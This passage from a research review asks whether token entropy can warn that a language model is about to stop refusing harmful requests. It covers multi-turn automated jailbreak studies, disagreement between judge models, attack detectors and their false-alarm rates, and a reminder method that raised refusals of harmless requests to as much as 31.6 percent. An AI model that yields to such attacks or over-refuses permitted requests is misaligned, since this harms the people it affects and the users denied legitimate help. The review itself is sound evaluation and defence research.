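Outcome labels depend on a judge, and judges disagree. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) ran 15 conversations in which an attacking model pursued a harmful objective for up to ten turns. The targets were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. The same three models judged every answer on a scale from 1, an explicit refusal with no relevant content, to 5, full compliance. A score of 2 meant a soft refusal, which acknowledges the topic or offers alternatives.

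The refusal failed in four conversations, and all three judges scored those answers 4 or higher. Most of their disagreements were over whether a refusal was hard or soft. They gave one GPT-5.2 answer scores of 1, 2 and 1, and Owiredu-Ashley considers both readings defensible. The judges also differed in how often they gave a 3, which means partial compliance.

Confusing hard and soft refusals hardly affects a count of clear failures, but it could matter a great deal in a study of entropy, because soft refusals probably vary more in wording. Suppose a model gives 60 stock refusals with low entropy, 30 soft refusals with high entropy and 9 compliant answers, of which 3 have high entropy and 6 low. A third of the refusals and a third of the compliant answers have high entropy, so entropy predicts compliance no better than chance. If a strict judge mistakenly counts the soft refusals as failures,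 the AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.92, and entropy wrongly appears to be an excellent predictor of compliance.

The labels in Luo and colleagues' study show how large such differences can be. Of the 27 answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful, Qwen3-14B labelled only 14 harmful. The harmfulness score had the same AUROC under both judges, so the main result didn't depend on the choice of judge. For one automated attack, though, the success rate was 52 percent with Llama Guard's labels and 7 percent with Qwen3-14B's. Llama Guard had guided several of the attack searches, which tends to select answers that it labels harmful. Luo and colleagues excluded a third judge from their conclusions because it labelled about 30 percent of word-for-word refusals as successful attacks.

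A test should use at least two judges that played no part in choosing the prompts, have people check the borderline answers, and report partial compliance separately. If entropy predicts failure to refuse under only one judge, the result may reflect how that judge labels answers.

### Choices that change the number

Entropy also depends on settings unrelated to refusal, most obviously temperature. A study can control for temperature by computing every entropy at temperature 1, whatever temperature it samples at.

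Truncated sampling is easier to overlook. Top-p sampling, a common version, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales. Suppose a model gives "I cannot" a probability of 0.92, "I'm sorry" 0.05 and "Sure" 0.03, treating each opening as one token. The entropy is 0.33 nats. With top-p set to 0.9, only "I cannot" remains, so the entropy and the compliance probability are both zero. If 0.03 then moves from "I cannot" to "Sure", the full distribution's entropy rises slightly, to 0.42 nats. The truncated distribution now keeps both of those openings, so its entropy rises from zero to 0.24 nats and the compliance probability from zero to 6 percent. A study should record the full distribution, but it has to estimate compliance under the truncation that users get.

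The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, affects comparisons between models. If two models each open with "I'm sorry" half the time and "I cannot" half the time, their first-token entropies can still differ. A model with a single token for "I'm" has a first-token entropy of 0.69 nats. A model that splits "I'm" into two tokens always starts with "I", so its first-token entropy is zero and the 0.69 nats appear at the second token. The tokenizer also changes the average over an answer. An answer with 12 nats of entropy in total has a mean of 0.6 nats per token if it is split into 20 tokens and 0.4 if it is split into 30. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would make the two comparable.

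Mean entropy also varies with answer length. A test can avoid this by measuring entropy over a fixed number of opening words, which also gives a result before the model finishes answering.

### Interfaces that return a few probabilities or none

Some interfaces return only the most likely tokens at each position. Entropy calculated from those tokens is a good approximation when they hold nearly all the probability, as in a stock refusal, but a poor one when the distribution is flatter. Suppose the top five tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. They contribute 0.81 nats, and the other 0.10 of the probability is spread over tokens that the interface doesn't show. None of those can be more likely than the fifth, so they add at least 0.39 nats. They add the most, 1.31 nats, if they are all equally likely in a vocabulary of 50,000. The true entropy could therefore be anywhere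 from 1.20 to 2.13 nats, a range wider than any gap that Shen and colleagues found between safe and harmful answers. When the top five cover 0.999 of the probability, the hidden tokens add less than 0.02 nats.

Several leading models return no probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities, or set a custom temperature or top-p value, only with reasoning turned off. They can turn it off on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also lists log probabilities as unsupported on GPT-6 Astra.

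An interface that accepts requests for log probabilities may not return them reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported getting log probabilities from several GPT-5 models with reasoning off, in one case for the 20 most likely tokens. Other requests for more than one alternative token ended in server errors.

Anthropic's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. It also caps the temperature at 1, and Claude 4.7 and later models reject anything lower, so 1 is their only setting. Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, on Google's developer forum, that Google's equivalent interface rejected a request for log probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That report concerns an older model and only the compatibility interface.

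Testing next-token entropy on a closed model would require the provider's cooperation, although outside researchers can still sample the model's answers and count how many comply. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and those results may not carry over to closed models.

In reasoning models, the chain of thought often settles whether the model refuses before the visible answer begins, so researchers must also choose where to measure entropy. A researcher with full access could stop the chain at several points, record the entropy of the next token at each, and sample 50 continuations from there. The share that end in compliance estimates the probability of compliance given the reasoning so far. The researcher could then check whether entropy changes before that probability does, as it would have to in order to serve as a warning.

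### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of other requests. Among 100,000 requests there are 100 attacks, and the detector catches 90. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 other requests. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8 percent, are correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.09 percent.

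AUROC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, so it can't show that the share of correct alarms falls when attacks are rare. Test sets often contain as many attacks as harmless prompts, or a third as many, which makes that share much higher than it would be if attacks were rare.

The share of correct alarms is even lower if an alarm counts as correct only when the attack would have succeeded. With the rates from Luo and colleagues' filter, the same 100,000 requests would produce about 5,700 alarms, and 4 of them would be for successful attacks.

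When attackers prompt a model repeatedly, an operator could partly address the problem of false alarms by running the detector only after a refusal. If one in 20 of the follow-up messages is an attack, about 49 percent of the alarms would be right, assuming the detector keeps its original detection and false-alarm rates. But the false-alarm rate might rise above 5 percent, because people often rephrase harmless questions that a model has refused, and those questions tend to resemble harmful ones.

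### A useful intervention proves little about entropy

A study could skip the question of prediction and test whether acting on entropy makes models safer. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for reasoning models with a method called SafeRemind. At the end of each paragraph in the chain of thought, SafeRemind computes the entropy of the next token. If the entropy is *below* a threshold, it inserts a reminder to consider whether the request is harmful, along with a list of types of harm. By default, it inserts at most one reminder per chain.

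Kim, Jin and colleagues take a drop in entropy to mean that the model has committed to a line of reasoning, whether safe or unsafe, which is the opposite of treating high entropy as the danger sign. In their preliminary data, entropy barely distinguished harmful paragraphs of reasoning from safe ones, averaging 1.45 before the harmful paragraphs and 1.48 before the safe ones. It was lower, at 1.30, before paragraphs in which the model questioned the request.

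The SafeRemind paper tested its method on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model with 100 harmful requests and 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It also tried inserting the reminder when entropy was *above* a threshold.

| Reminder inserted | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 53.0 | 4.4 |
| Entropy below 0.5 (default) | 90.0 | 19.2 |
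| Entropy below 1.0 | 94.0 | 27.2 |
| Entropy above 0.5 | 90.0 | 24.4 |
| Entropy above 1.0 | 86.0 | 18.4 |
| Entropy above 1.5 | 73.0 | 8.8 |
| Always | 100.0 | 31.6 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.0 inserts the reminder in more places. The share of safe answers rose by four percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests rose from 19.2 to 27.2 percent. Some of those refusals may not be real, because any answer containing a phrase from a set list, which includes "illegal" and "unethical", counts as a refusal. A reminder about crime could easily lead a model to use such words in a helpful answer.

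Inserting the reminder when entropy was above 1.0 worked almost as well as inserting it when entropy was below 0.5. The results differed by four safe answers out of 100 and two refusals of harmless requests out of 250. If low entropy marked the moment when a reminder was needed, reversing the rule should have worsened the results more. The simplest explanation is that the reminder itself accounts for most of the effect and the threshold mainly controls how often it appears. A control that inserted the same number of reminders at random points would show whether timing matters. Khalid and colleagues included a control of this kind when they tested restarts triggered by entropy.

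Shen and colleagues made models safer by rewarding low entropy in answers, while SafeRemind made a model safer by treating low entropy in the chain of thought as a reason to intervene. Both methods can work because they apply to different parts of the text. But neither success can establish what entropy means, because the first method treats low entropy as a mark of safety and the second treats it as a warning.

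### A decisive experiment

The test should include prompts that separate entropy from compliance, since on most existing test sets the two rise together.

| Model's response | Compliance probability | Expected entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal in stock words | Near 0 | Low |
| Firm refusal in varied words | Near 0 | High |
| Hesitant refusal | About 0.1 to 0.4 | Medium to high |
| Confident compliance in a fixed format | Near 1 | Low |
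| Answer to an open-ended harmless request | Not applicable | High |

If entropy tracks the loss of a refusal, it should be higher for hesitant refusals than for firm ones, however they are worded, and it shouldn't flag harmless open-ended requests. Confident compliance in a fixed format is the hardest case, because entropy would have to show that the refusal has disappeared completely.

The experiment could run as follows:

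1. Choose several families of open models, and set some aside for the final test.
2. For each prompt, record the full first-token distribution at temperature 1, along with the refusal margin and the share of probability that its word lists don't cover.
3. Sample 50 answers at the settings users get, and have independent judges label them.
4. Reword each harmful request and continue each conversation over several turns, repeating the measurement and the sampling every time.
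5. Fit a prediction of compliance with and without entropy, then compare the two on new answers from the models set aside.

Fifty samples give only a moderately precise estimate of the compliance probability. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{50}}$$

which is about 0.07 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.03 when *p* is 0.05. If all 50 answers are refusals, the true probability could still be nearly 6 percent, so prompts that look like firm refusals need more samples.

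For the comparison in step 5, a simple model would be

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,m + c\,L + d_{\text{type}} + k\,H$$

where *m* is the refusal margin, *L* the length of the prompt or conversation, $d_{\text{type}}$ an adjustment for the type of prompt, and *H* the entropy. Leaving out the last term gives the baseline. Entropy would have to improve predictions for models and types of attack that played no part in the fitting. An improvement that vanished once the prediction also took account of the uncovered probability would point to incomplete word lists.

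The baseline shouldn't be too easy to beat. In Luo and colleagues' data, predictions based on little more than each wrapper family's success rate had an AUROC of about 0.77.

Researchers should not expect an AUROC near 1 for predicting whether a single answer will comply, because the same prompt can produce both compliance and refusal. If half the prompts have a compliance probability of 0.1 and half have 0.3, even someone who knew every probability exactly would achieve an AUROC of only 0.66. Researchers can estimate this ceiling from the repeated samples and report it alongside entropy's AUROC.

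A convincing test would follow the same request across rewordings and turns, because the claim concerns a *rise* in entropy, and a change may be less informative than a level. Among requests that Llama refused in plain form, Luo and colleagues' score after wrapping predicted success with an AUROC of 0.254, well away from chance but in the reversed direction. The change in score from plain to wrapped had an AUROC of 0.421, which is closer to chance. The test would also need to include conversations in which the model keeps refusing. Salmani and Lewis found that safe-response rates fell with persistence, but in the *ADVERSA* conversations where no refusal failed, scores settled towards refusal by turns six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley ran each combination of model and objective only once, so this may not be typical.

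A test that uses an automated attacker should also check that the attacker keeps pursuing its objective. Owiredu-Ashley's attacker refused to write three of its prompts, so the target model had nothing to resist on those turns. In earlier runs of up to 30 turns, the attacker gradually dropped its objective and began to thank the other model. If entropy fell in those conversations, the cause could simply be the friendlier exchange.

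Finally, thousands of answers can provide very little independent evidence. Luo and colleagues made 23 comparisons across models and attacks, all using the same 200 requests, and calculated that these were equivalent to about 2.5 independent comparisons. The number of distinct requests and model families therefore matters more than the number of samples. All versions of a request should also be used either for fitting or for testing, not both. Otherwise the prediction could succeed because it was fitted to the same requests it is tested on.
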